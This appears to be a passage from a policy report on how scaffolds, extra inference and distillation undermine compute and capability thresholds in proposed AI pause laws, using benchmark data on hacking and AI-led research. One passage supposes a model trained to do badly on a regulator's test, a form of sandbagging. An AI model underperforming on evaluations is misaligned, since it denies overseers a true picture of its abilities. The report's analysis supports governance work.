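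Goemans and colleagues expect simple additions to matter less as models improve, but they think complex scaffolds could help strong models more than weak ones. The evidence so far is mixed. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra gained more points than Sol from a better memory, though the two played different sets of games. In the skill-file study, the models that started with the highest scores generally did not gain the most.

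### Whether a scaffold makes up the open-weight lag

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind closed ones at hacking, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The best open-weight model tested, GLM-5.2, came out in June 2026. On 70 short tasks it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. On long simulated attacks it performed like Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

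The lag may be slightly shorter, because AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models. AISI also warned that open-weight models might not repeat the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026. It says a joint assessment with its American counterpart found that a later Chinese model, Kimi K3, also trailed the leading American closed models.

The skill-file study can show directly whether an augmented open-weight model can catch up, because most of the models ran in the same scaffold. The scores below are all from OpenHands.

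| Model | Weights | Without skill files | With skill files |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 51.5% | 67.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 45.7% | 54.1% |
| GLM 5.1 | Open | 32.7% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 26.9% | 50.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Open | 27.5% | 44.7% |

On these tasks, written instructions called skill files were enough to lift an open-weight model past closed models. GLM 5.1 with skill files beat every closed model that worked without them. DeepSeek V4 Pro with skill files beat Claude Opus 4.8 and came within 1.4 points of GPT-5.5, both without skill files.

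However, users of closed models can install the same files. The files roughly halved GPT-5.5's lead over GLM 5.1, from 18.8 points when neither model had them to 8.9 when both did. GLM 5.1 stayed ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, but the use of OpenHands may have affected that result. The older Opus 4.7 scored 61.2% with skill files in Anthropic's own scaffold and only 53.1% in OpenHands.

The reduction was fairly general. In OpenHands, the six models from Chinese developers, which mostly publish their weights, gained an average of 21.1 points from skill files, compared with 12.2 for the nine from American companies. This may be partly because weaker models have more to learn from the instructions, although the weakest model in the study gained the least.

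Extra computation can also let a weaker model match or outscore a stronger one on particular tests. Goemans and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3.2, another open-weight model, outscored Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several well-known tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. The small Qwen model that matched o3-mini at competition mathematics is a similar case, and o3-mini had no scaffold.

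This evidence does not show that a scaffold would close the gap AISI measured in hacking. Li and colleagues included only seven cybersecurity tasks. In AISI's 32-step test, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the security knowledge for the next step or could not sustain a long plan. If it could not sustain the plan, better memory might help a good deal, as it did on ARC-AGI-3. If it lacked the knowledge, a skill file written by someone who had that knowledge might supply some of it.

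Lower prices also help open-weight models catch up, but only to a limited extent. A full run of that test cost about $85 with either Claude model and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude. But DeepSeek V4 Pro got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from seven months earlier that was not at the frontier even then. More attempts help little if the model has almost no chance of getting past a particular step.

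Based on a lag of 4 to 6 months, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027, Help Net Security reports. That forecast depends on developers continuing to train new open-weight models. If a pause stopped that training, people with open-weight models would have to catch up mainly through better scaffolds, more computation and whatever fine-tuning the rules still allowed.

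Evidence is scarcest for models that fit on one ordinary machine. None of the open-weight models in the skill-file study is as small as gpt-oss-20b. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a lightweight closed model with the lowest starting score in the study, gained only 4.1 points from the files, although MiniMax M2.7 started two points higher and gained 16.8. Davidson and colleagues noted that the smallest versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools at all. A model apparently has to be fairly competent to use a scaffold well, and how small such a model can be depends on how well developers train it.

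## Defining covered systems by capability

On the public ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% in one scaffold and 38.3% in another. If a law covered every system that scored above 25%, Sol's coverage would depend on which scaffold the tester chose. Any law that defines AI systems by what they can do has to deal with this problem. A training-compute threshold avoids it, because a new scaffold doesn't change how much computation went into training.

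### One model, several scores

Write S(m, s, b) for the score of model m in scaffold s with budget b, where the budget is the computation or money allowed for each task. A law that refers to a model's capability needs a single number, and the obvious choice is the highest score:

C(m) = the maximum of S(m, s, b) over all pairs (s, b) in a set E

Let E be the set of scaffold-and-budget combinations that count, and let C be a model's best result across them. Adding a combination to E can raise C but can't lower it. If E included every possible scaffold, nobody could work out C, because most of those scaffolds don't exist yet. A tester who tried fifty would learn only that C is at least as high as the best result among them. The law therefore has to specify a smaller set, and that choice largely determines which models the law covers.

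The table uses invented scores on a test of hacking ability. The law covers any model that scores above 60.

| What the law counts | Score in January | Score in December |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, no scaffold | 42 (below the line) | 42 (below) |
| Best public scaffold, $10 per task | 60 (on the line) | 71 (above) |
| Best public scaffold, $1,000 per task | 73 (above) | 84 (above) |

If the law uses the $10 budget, it doesn't cover the model in January but does in December, even though the weights haven't changed. Somebody may have published a better scaffold, or inference may have become cheaper, so that $10 buys more attempts. Stating the budget in tokens would remove the effect of prices but not of new scaffolds. The score without a scaffold is stable, but it is a poor guide to what a determined user could do.

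### What larger budgets reveal

McFadyen and colleagues measured how much the budget alone can change a score. They tested three Anthropic models and three OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, in the same plain scaffold. Each model ran every task ten times and could submit up to 999 answers per run. In half the runs, the scaffold returned whether each answer was right or, on the medical test, a partial score. In the other half, it only confirmed that the answer had been received.

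| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Average gain beyond the usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
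| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

On the two software tests, the largest budget was at least ten times the low end of the usual range but less than twice the high end. The gains in the table start from the high end, so the small gains on these tests are unsurprising. The FrontierMath figure is also rough, since it comes from 12 problems and varied widely between models.

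For each test, the researchers plotted average performance against the number of tokens a model had used. They treated a curve as nearly flat if, at the largest budget, it was rising by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. On TerminalBench, all six models were still improving faster than that. So were all ten models that AISI had tested on 71 short hacking challenges, with up to 50 million tokens per run. On HealthBench, every model had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

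Both weak and strong models can have flat curves. In AISI's 32-step simulated attack, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview both levelled off before reaching the token limit. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have run out of ability early, whereas Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps.

On several tests, newer models improved most on the hardest tasks, but they did not consistently need fewer tokens. A regulator who tested every generation with the same small token budget would therefore tend to underestimate each one by more than the last.

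On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, compared with 9.3 when it wasn't. A law would also have to specify whether the model gets this feedback. A hacker usually finds out quickly whether a break-in has worked, but someone asking for medical advice may not know for months whether it was good.

The scoring was generous in that a run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most of the tests. Counting any correct answer makes sense for a danger like hacking, where the user can tell which attempt succeeded. The scores are otherwise lower bounds, because nobody tailored the scaffold to the tasks.

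McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators report performance across a range of budgets instead of a single score. This would give regulators much better information, but lawmakers would still have to choose the budget and score at which a system is covered.

### "More powerful than GPT-4"

The 2023 open letter called for a pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, so only those training a model could breach it. The letter doesn't specify how to compare a model with GPT-4. GPT-3.5 in an agent loop beat some of the published scores for GPT-4 answering once, so the result depends on whether both models are run in an agent loop.

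Giving both models the best available scaffold and the same budget would be fairer. It would also make the standard more stable, since a new scaffold could change their order only by helping one more than the other. Skill files did this in the study by Li and colleagues, moving GLM 5.1 from well behind Claude Opus 4.8 to slightly ahead of it. "More powerful" also implies a single scale, but a model can easily be better than GPT-4 at mathematics and worse at recalling facts.

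### "Can easily be modified to exhibit"

The early September summary by Sanders and Casar defined superintelligence partly as a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities matching or exceeding those of humans across a broad range of tasks. Their announcement later that month, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, described an AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains. This description is much narrower, since today's best models arguably already match people on a broad range of tasks. The announcement also didn't mention systems that could easily be modified to gain such abilities, though press releases often omit such details.

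The phrase makes a model's legal status depend on what other people could turn it into. In the formula, E contains every combination that someone could easily build, whether or not anyone has tried it. A company therefore couldn't escape the ban by selling a model and its scaffold separately.

The word "easily" is difficult to apply because a modification that takes OpenAI an afternoon might take a hobbyist a year. The federal assault weapons ban of 1994 used similar language, restricting ammunition magazines that "can be readily restored or converted to accept" more than ten rounds. A court can examine a magazine and hear evidence about the time and tools needed to convert it, and its finding will probably still hold the following year. But every published scaffold adds an easy way to modify a model, so a company could legally release a model and find a year later that a stranger's software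 had brought it under the ban.

### The precursor traits

Reason reports that the bill separately bans "precursor" characteristics, which it defines as any that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, and would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one of them. The first is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. According to Roll Call, the others include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and an AI's ability to modify its own functions.

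This ban applies to systems, so it most naturally covers a model with its scaffold. But as reported, it doesn't specify a score, scaffold or budget for judging whether a system has the listed traits. "Capacity" suggests the most anyone could get a system to do, even with untried methods, whereas "displays" suggests only what someone has seen it do. The two readings could lead to very different conclusions about a model whose users have never put it in a good scaffold.

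The research trait is harder to assess because how much an AI speeds up research also depends on who is using it. The same model might greatly accelerate work at a company with thousands of researchers and a huge supply of chips, but not for a sports club's treasurer. An evaluator could test whether a system can design and run experiments, but could measure the acceleration only within a particular organisation.

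Deception, by contrast, takes very little ability. Almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie if asked. If the bill's wording is as broad as Roll Call's description, the ban could cover gpt-oss-20b even without a scaffold.

### Who would be liable for a wrapped open-weight model

Suppose a company publishes a model's weights, an independent programmer publishes a scaffold, and a customer runs the two together. The model alone is below the law's capability threshold, but the combined system is above it. The table shows who would probably be responsible under each wording.

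| Wording | Company that trained the model | Programmer who wrote the scaffold | Customer who runs the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| "More powerful than GPT-4" | Not liable, since the bare model is below the line | Not liable, since no training took place | Not liable, for the same reason |
| "Can easily be modified to exhibit" | Liable if adding the scaffold was easy | Liable if the programmer ran the two together | Liable |
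| Precursor traits | Unclear, since the bare model doesn't display the trait | Liable if the programmer ran the two together | Liable |

A scaffold without a model is hardly an AI system, so publishing one might not break the second or third rule. But a programmer normally has to test a scaffold with a model, and would then have developed and possessed the combined system. Under the "easily modified" wording, the company could be liable even if it did not know about the programmer. Tom's Guide reports that the superintelligence ban also covers acquiring and distributing a system, so people who only downloaded or shared the weights could be liable too.

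According to Tom's Guide, the prison terms could apply to "unaffiliated individuals" as well as to company decision-makers. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that some offenders could instead face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. These penalties cover both reckless and deliberate breaches.

In American criminal law, recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious and unjustified risk. Any company that releases weights knows that people will build scaffolds around them, but it may not know that a particular scaffold will produce a banned ability. Thorough testing would normally help its defence, but if the tests showed that the model was close to having that ability and the company released it anyway, prosecutors could use the results to prove that it knew the risk. A law like this should protect companies that test properly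 and act on the results, because otherwise some will avoid testing.

Goemans and colleagues suggest a more sensible division of responsibility, in which model developers would assess the effects of standard scaffolds and larger inference budgets, and the makers of unusually capable systems built on those models would share responsibility for the risk. They note that product liability and other existing laws often require this already. The customer in the example may be harder to deal with, since a private individual running downloaded weights has no product to inspect and no obvious reason to come forward.

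### Objections to capability bans

Del Schlangen argues in Reason that the precursor ban would outlaw current models. He relies mainly on the sponsors' announcement, which said that current models can hack into computers by getting around restrictions and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the ban's list. He writes that it might be debatable whether AI "greatly" accelerates research at Anthropic, but that "automate" has no such qualifier.

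This is a good argument about how the sponsors understand their bill, but a weaker one about how a court would read it. A press release doesn't define a legal term, and a court could decide that automating "the process" of AI research means doing nearly all of it. Casar's words in the same announcement support a narrower reading, since he described the banned ability as developing new AI "instead of humans". On that reading, a coding assistant that helps a researcher would be legal, but a group of agents that ran a whole research programme might be banned.

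The sponsors could also accept Schlangen's conclusion. Casar said the bill would "immediately halt" dangerous abilities, which implies that some exist now. But then companies that use or sell current models would need to know what to switch off.

Lawyers have a broader objection to bans defined by an outcome, such as a ban on AI that could disempower humanity. Nobody can test for that ability by letting a system try, so a prosecutor would have to rely on predictions, and the company could find experts who predicted otherwise. Criminal laws must also give fair warning of what they forbid, and American courts can strike down those that are too vague. By contrast, a developer can calculate a training run's compute before it starts.

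Defenders of capability definitions reply that a precise rule can miss what matters. The assault weapons ban identified guns by model and specific features, but critics complain that it left more powerful hunting rifles legal. Training compute has a similar weakness, since with the right scaffold, a small model that the MIRI draft would allow can match a prohibited one on some tests. Goemans and colleagues expect rules based on a model's own capability profile to become less effective as more of the improvement in performance comes from scaffolds and inference.

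The legal objection to defining systems by capability is strongest when the outcomes are vague. A score on a named test, with a stated scaffold, budget and level of feedback, is nearly as definite as a FLOP count. A company would still have a strong incentive to train its model to do badly on that test, so the regulator would need to keep some of the tasks secret and replace them regularly.

### Fixing the user's resources and time

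According to Goemans and colleagues, developers increasingly ask what someone with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, rather than what the model could do at its best. Finding a model's best performance is called elicitation, so a rule based on the developers' question is an elicitation standard. A law could use this standard to define E.

For example, the law could cover any model that two skilled engineers could get to break into a defended network within a month, using public software and $50,000 of inference. This standard would give "easily" and "capacity" a meaning that evaluators could test. It could also settle much of who is liable: the company would be liable for anything the two engineers could achieve, and a customer who spent $5 million or built a far better scaffold would be liable for the result.

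The right imaginary user could depend on the danger. McFadyen and colleagues point out that results at large budgets indicate what well-funded groups could do, while results at small budgets indicate what almost anyone could do. A legislature might choose one person with a few hundred dollars if it is worried about amateurs making biological weapons, and a criminal gang with several million if it is worried about attacks on power grids.

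Such a standard would still need updating, because public software improves. Zvi's *RTFB* describes a model bill from 2024 that would require monthly checks for gains in capability for AI systems of "medium concern" and permits for systems of high concern. Monthly checks would catch most new scaffolds fairly soon. If a closed model crossed the capability threshold, its developer could restrict it the same day, but for an open-weight model the check would do little more than warn people.

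The tests would also be expensive. On SWE-Bench Pro alone, McFadyen and colleagues ran each model ten times on each of 100 tasks and allowed up to 30 million tokens per run, or at most 30 billion tokens per model. Evaluators could save money by testing at moderate token budgets and extrapolating to larger ones. Goemans and colleagues think forecasting is promising for extra inference, whose effects follow fairly regular curves, but harder for scaffolds. A regulator would probably have to add a safety margin for scaffolds that nobody had built yet.

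Even a well-funded evaluator could miss something. Goemans and colleagues concede that developers may not foresee everything that later users will get out of a model. A developer testing its own product also has a reason not to try too hard, and independent evaluators would help with that. Some users also have resources that money can't buy. An intelligence agency with a collection of undisclosed software flaws, for example, might get much more out of a model than a private evaluator with the same budget.

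Finally, evaluators need at least a partly trained model to test, so an elicitation standard can't determine whether a company may start a training run. A pause would still need something like a compute threshold for that decision, but the standard could determine which finished models companies may release and which existing ones need limits on how people run them.

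## How progress could continue through a training-only pause

A limit on training compute can stop a company from building its next large model, but the company keeps its chips, researchers and existing models. It could use those models to generate data for smaller training runs or to work on AI research. It could also spend its training budget on inference and scaffolds.

### Turning extra inference into better weights

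Distillation means training a model on another model's outputs, or on its own outputs produced with more computation. If a model needs many attempts to find a good answer, a developer can train it on that answer so it needs fewer attempts next time.

Suppose a company has a million programming problems with thorough tests. Its model attempts each problem 64 times, a script discards every program that fails the tests, and the company fine-tunes the model on the rest. If the model solves a problem one time in twenty, 64 attempts have about a 96% chance of producing a correct program. If it solves a problem one time in a thousand, the chance falls to 6%, so most problems that hard contribute nothing to the first cycle. But if the fine-tuning raises the model's success rate on them to one in a hundred, 64 attempts will solve about 47% of them in the second cycle.

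In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Toby Ord takes AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, as proof that such cycles can work. The program used a network, which started with random weights, to suggest moves and estimate who would win. Two copies played 25,000 games against each other, calling the network thousands of times to look ahead. This search produced much stronger moves than the network's first guesses. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search favoured and the winners of the games, and repeated the process with the improved network.

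Within 72 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero could win 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days, its estimated rating was 5,185 with search, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without search it still rated 3,055, about the level of a human professional, so much of what the search had found was now in the weights.

Ord thinks a similar process might work for language models. A developer would have a model reason at length, train it to give the same answers without the reasoning, and repeat the process. He is unsure how much progress this would bring, because the gains might level off quickly, each step might need a larger model, or the method might work only in fields such as mathematics and programming. Go also has a perfect verifier, because the rules determine who won. With a weaker verifier, some wrong answers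 pass and become training data.

When Ord argues that inference could undermine training thresholds, he mainly means extra computation after a model's release. His concern about distillation is that a company could use it to improve its internal models a long way without outsiders knowing. He says the computation would count towards the EU's training threshold, but the EU requires oversight only once a company deploys the model. Ruiloba Portilla does apply the distillation argument to thresholds, arguing that if each cycle produces a better model of about the same size, a limit based on the size of the original training run becomes a poor guide to what the model can do.

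He could not observe such cycles in public data, but he found conditions that favour them. Developers increasingly train models that are smaller, and on more text, than would make the best use of their training compute. Relative to the most compute-efficient size, models have shrunk by about half every 15 months. Smaller models cost less to run, so they can produce training material more cheaply.

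The cost of reaching a given score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined set of tests, has also fallen by a median factor of 73 per year. At that rate, reasoning that costs $1 million to generate today would cost about $14,000 in a year. But the estimate is very uncertain. It rose to 32,000 when Ruiloba Portilla gave more weight to the more precise trends, and fell to 27 when he also left out one unusual score level.

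Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges that this evidence is circumstantial. Companies with millions of users want small, cheap models whether or not they use them for distillation. The cost figures also track the cheapest model that reaches each score, so part of the decline comes from training new models. During a pause, the cost of running an existing model would fall only as chips and software improved. He also cites research in which models below a certain size could not learn rare, complex tasks however much data they had. Repeated cycles with a small model would probably reach that limit eventually.

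### Whether the cycles fit under a post-training limit

The MIRI draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training could restrict distillation, depending on the model's size and what counts toward the limit. Running a model takes about two operations per weight per token, compared with six for training. For each token, gpt-oss-20b uses only 3.6 billion of its weights, and gpt-oss-120b uses only 5.1 billion.

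In the programming example, suppose each attempt takes 10,000 tokens and the company keeps an average of two correct programs per problem. The model then generates 640 billion tokens per cycle and trains on 20 billion of them. The table also includes a model that uses a trillion weights per token, Ord's rough figure for a GPT-4-level model.

| Model | FLOP to write the attempts | FLOP to train on the best | Cycles under the limit, counting training only | Cycles under the limit, counting both |
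|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.6 × 10^21 | 4.3 × 10^20 | 231 | 19 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.5 × 10^21 | 6.1 × 10^20 | 163 | 14 |
| Model with a trillion weights | 1.3 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 0 | 0 |

The limit would therefore stop this kind of distillation in a very large model but allow many cycles in a small one. Generating the attempts takes about ten times as much computation as training on them, so a limit that covers both would allow far fewer cycles than one that covers only training. A developer could also generate the attempts at one site and train at another, and inspectors at the first site would see only ordinary inference.

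If the limit applied to each run separately, a developer could stay under it by splitting post-training into several runs. To prevent this, a regulator would have to add up all the computation used in a model's post-training, including the computation used to generate its training data.

The American bill's pause would leave much more room, because it would not stop anyone from fine-tuning gpt-oss-120b until the model's total training compute reached 10^25 FLOP, and later fine-tuning may not count towards that total at all. If it does count, the remaining 5 × 10^24 FLOP would cover about 8,000 cycles, counting only the training. The gains would probably level off long before then.

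### Memory and continual learning

Continual learning means a model keeps learning from its work after release. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the pace of AI progress, treats it as an open problem. One difficulty is that training a model on new material can damage what it learned earlier.

Memory in a scaffold can achieve some of the same results without training, as with the treasurer's saved note about day-first dates. If the company that runs her agent instead fine-tuned the model on each day's corrections overnight, she might not notice any difference. But a training-only pause could cover the fine-tuning, because it changes the weights, and would not cover the note.

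Other methods are harder to classify. A developer can leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, that runs alongside them. A system can also adjust its weights while working on one task and restore them afterwards. A rule that covered only permanent changes to the original weights would miss both.

The amount of computation used for continual learning varies widely. Someone who trained gpt-oss-20b on a million tokens of work every night would need more than 10,000 years to use 10^23 FLOP. A company that ran 30,000 agents on gpt-oss-120b, and trained the model on a million tokens from each agent every day, would use that much in less than four months. A cumulative limit could therefore restrict continual learning at a large company without affecting individual users.

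For now, memory seems a weak substitute for training. In the study by Li and colleagues, models that wrote their own skill files did worse than models with none. Better memory helped GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra a lot in puzzle games, but mostly by letting them keep track of the game they were playing. If somebody solves continual learning, the distinction between running and training a model will be much harder to enforce.

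### Agents doing AI research

A training-only pause would also let companies keep using existing models for AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes several ways to track this work. The company estimated that its model Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, "leads" means the model can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously. About 30,000 agents were working on the company's most-used internal platform at any one time.

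These figures measure who does the work, not how much faster it goes, which METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addresses. METR studied internal data and interviewed staff over about 11 weeks. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the assessment's main findings. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled relative to the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and attributed the increase mostly to AI. It would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

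METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. A limit on training might still have made a difference, because the acceleration could have required training compute even if that compute was growing no faster than before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the acceleration involved three unreleased models, whose training runs finished between July and October 2026. If those runs were above the limit, a pause that began in June would have stopped them.

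The evidence is also hard to check. The public report leaves out most of what METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. Staff using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, but METR called such answers hard to interpret. In May 2026, METR had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and framing, among other things. In KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to say exactly how much.

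Evidence from outside Anthropic is less dramatic. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest. He made little use of Anthropic data because the company had released less detail, so his argument does not directly contradict METR. Epoch AI found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers, and warned that progress in other work might not have sped up as much.

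### How much research pays off without a large run

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gives some idea of what agents could do with small experiments. It tested how well models choose experiments and interpret the results. Each model proposed experiments, and a separate coding agent, the same for every model, carried them out. The eight tasks included choosing training data, training language models and making models resist hostile prompts. The researchers recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions and compared the models with the best human attempt at each task.

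Claude Opus 5.5 reached results comparable to the experts' with 2.3 times less experimental computation (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and at about a thirtieth of the cost. This measure of efficiency has doubled about every three months among leading models since December 2025. But the quality of the models' final results doubled at a steady rate, about every 14.6 months, from 2023 to 2026.

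Each attempt had at most 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. At the chip's peak speed of roughly 10^15 operations per second, 40 hours amounts to about 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP, a seventieth of the level at which monitoring of training would begin under the MIRI draft. Agents could therefore run experiments like these throughout a pause based on compute.

However, Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks that gave quick feedback and let an expert make good progress with one chip. A method that works at this scale may fail in a model trained with a million times as much computation, and developers could not find out without a larger run. The improvement since December also came from newly trained models. If a pause kept agents on the same model, their judgement could improve only through better scaffolds, more inference or permitted fine-tuning.

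How soon research becomes useful depends on its subject. A better scaffold or a faster way to run a model helps immediately. A better fine-tuning method helps after a fairly small training run. A new way to pre-train large models is the least useful during a pause, because its main benefit comes from a run that the pause forbids.

Even then, developers could use it to get more out of the training runs that remain legal. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues assume, a model as capable as gpt-oss-120b could be trained within the MIRI draft's limit after about 18 months. If AI agents doubled the pace of that research, the improvement would be ninefold a year and the wait would fall to about nine months. METR's estimate does not show that agents would double the pace under a pause, because it covers one company's overall progress and that company could still do large runs.

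The MIRI draft restricts algorithm research to prevent this, but a pause on training runs alone would leave that research unrestricted. The American bill's ban on precursor traits could also apply to the agents, although Reason reports that the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it.

### Moving money and staff to inference

If companies cannot start large training runs, they have a strong reason to use their chips for inference instead. With the computation from one 10^26 FLOP training run, a model with a trillion weights could write about 50 trillion tokens. That is nearly 400 times as many as OpenAI's agents wrote while solving the Navier–Stokes problem, though this leaves out the computation the agents needed to read each other's messages.

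Researchers would also have more time to work on scaffolds. Ord points out that getting past the plateaus in extra inference takes substantial work by scientists and engineers. A pause would free them to do that work. A similar shift happened in 2024, when employees at leading laboratories reported disappointing results from larger pre-training runs and OpenAI introduced models that reasoned for longer. The precedent is only partial, because OpenAI also trained those models with reinforcement learning, which a pause might limit.

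Supporters of a training-only pause can reply that they want some of this progress. The 2023 letter asked researchers to make existing systems more accurate and robust, and the new scaffolds would run on models that people already know fairly well. A pause might also move resources into safety. Mint reports that in one week of July 2026, Anthropic used about 6% of its research computing power for safety work, so it could use far more. But a training-only pause would not require any company to do this, and scaffolds that make agents more useful would usually earn more money than safety work.

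Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, by contrast, urged companies in September 2026 to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", according to KSL. That goal could cover distillation and better fine-tuning as well as large training runs. Companies that merely switched methods might not be slowing down in this sense.

### A jump when the pause ends

Opponents of a pause often argue that progress would build up unseen and arrive all at once when the pause ended. Suppose that before a two-year pause, the compute used in the largest training runs was growing fourfold each year, and better algorithms were cutting the compute needed for a given result to a third each year. Together, this has the same effect as multiplying training compute by 12 each year.

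If companies kept buying chips and improving algorithms at the same rates, their first large run after the pause could be equivalent to a run 144 times as large as the last one before it. Without a pause, developers would probably have made the same increase in several steps, and people could have studied the models in between. Scaffolds built during the pause could make the jump even larger, because many of them would work with the new model immediately.

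At most, the new model would catch up with the pre-pause trend once it was trained, unless the pause had sped up work on scaffolds and algorithms. A pause would also probably slow the underlying trends, because researchers could not test their ideas in large models and investors would have less reason to pay for chips that companies could not use for training. If both trends ran at half their previous pace, the jump would be 12-fold instead of 144-fold.

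No developer has stopped frontier training for long enough to test this argument. OpenAI's pause in August 2026 lasted two weeks and covered only some of its work, so it provides little evidence about the effects of two years of stored-up research and chips.

The size of the jump also depends on how the pause ends. A regulator could raise the training limit in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, and require tests of each new generation before the next increase. Those tests would have to include the scaffolds built during the pause, or the regulator would underestimate the first new models. Companies would press for larger steps, especially if foreign competitors had never paused, and a government that had promised a temporary halt might struggle to refuse.

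## Counting or limiting computation at inference

A company that moved its chips from training to inference during a pause would stay below any threshold on training compute. Toby Ord warned in a February 2025 essay for Forethought that this could make the whole approach fail. The company could use 100,000 times the usual computation on only a few important tasks and get results that normally require a new generation of model. Ord thought that deep research, an OpenAI agent that searches the web and writes reports, might already outperform a system pre-trained with 10^26 FLOP, even though its own training used less.

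Ord also cautioned that the gains level off, so a GPT-4-level model might be unable to use most of a 100,000-fold increase in computation. However, OpenAI had already shown o3 making use of 10,000 times as much computation as the company's smallest reasoning model.

Heavy inference also limits how much a system can be used. Once a developer finishes training a model, the same chips can run many copies of it, millions by Dario Amodei's estimate. If each task needs 100 times the inference, the developer can serve only 1% as many tasks. The first systems to match people at some job might cost more than employing them, which would give governments time to study the systems. Users of open-weight models would have to pay for the inference themselves, so those models would spread dangerous abilities less widely.

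These are good arguments for limiting a pause to training if the main fear is sudden mass automation, but they are weaker if the fear is a single harmful project. Someone who wants one successful cyberattack doesn't need a million copies of a model, and may be willing to pay a lot to run the few copies the attack requires.

### A lower training threshold

The least disruptive response is to go on counting only training compute but set the threshold lower, to leave room for augmentation. Suppose a regulator wants no system to perform better than a bare model trained with E FLOP. If augmentation is worth a factor g in training compute, the threshold T should be

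T = E / g

If E is 10^26 FLOP, a margin g of 10 gives a threshold of 10^25, as in the American bill, and a margin of 100 gives 10^24, as in the MIRI draft. A developer could therefore train another gpt-oss-120b, at 5 × 10^24 FLOP, with a margin of 10 but not with a margin of 100.

Scher and colleagues chose the 10^24 limit partly as a buffer against better algorithms, but not against augmentation. A regulator who wanted to allow for both would have to divide the limit by the gain from each. The table uses their assumption that algorithms improve threefold each year.

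| Value of augmentation (g) | Threshold now | Threshold needed after two years of better algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10^25 FLOP | 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 100 | 10^24 FLOP | 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP |

Choosing g is the hard part, because it varies so much between tasks. Ord's rule of thumb is that extra inference helps most on problems that people solve by slow, methodical thinking. So g might be 100 for finding flaws in software and 2 for judging a business plan. A regulator worried about hacking should use the figure for hacking, because an average over all tasks would set the threshold too high. But the lower threshold would apply to every model, including those that are no use for hacking.

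The regulator also can't work out g by multiplying the gains from separate techniques. The only reliable way to find the combined gain is to test the techniques together. Suppose a model fails 50 out of 100 tasks. Extra attempts would let it complete 20 of them, and a better memory would also let it complete 20, but 15 of those are the same tasks. Together the two techniques add 25 tasks, not 40. Multiplying can also underestimate the gain. If a model has no chance on a task without being given the procedure, extra attempts alone add nothing, and written instructions alone might raise its chance to only 1% per attempt. With both, it will probably succeed within a few hundred attempts.

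The regulator could also count the same gain twice. Reasoning models already use a lot of inference on an ordinary answer, so if the regulator sets E based on how these models perform, E already includes part of the benefit of augmentation. Dividing by the full g then makes the threshold lower than it needs to be.

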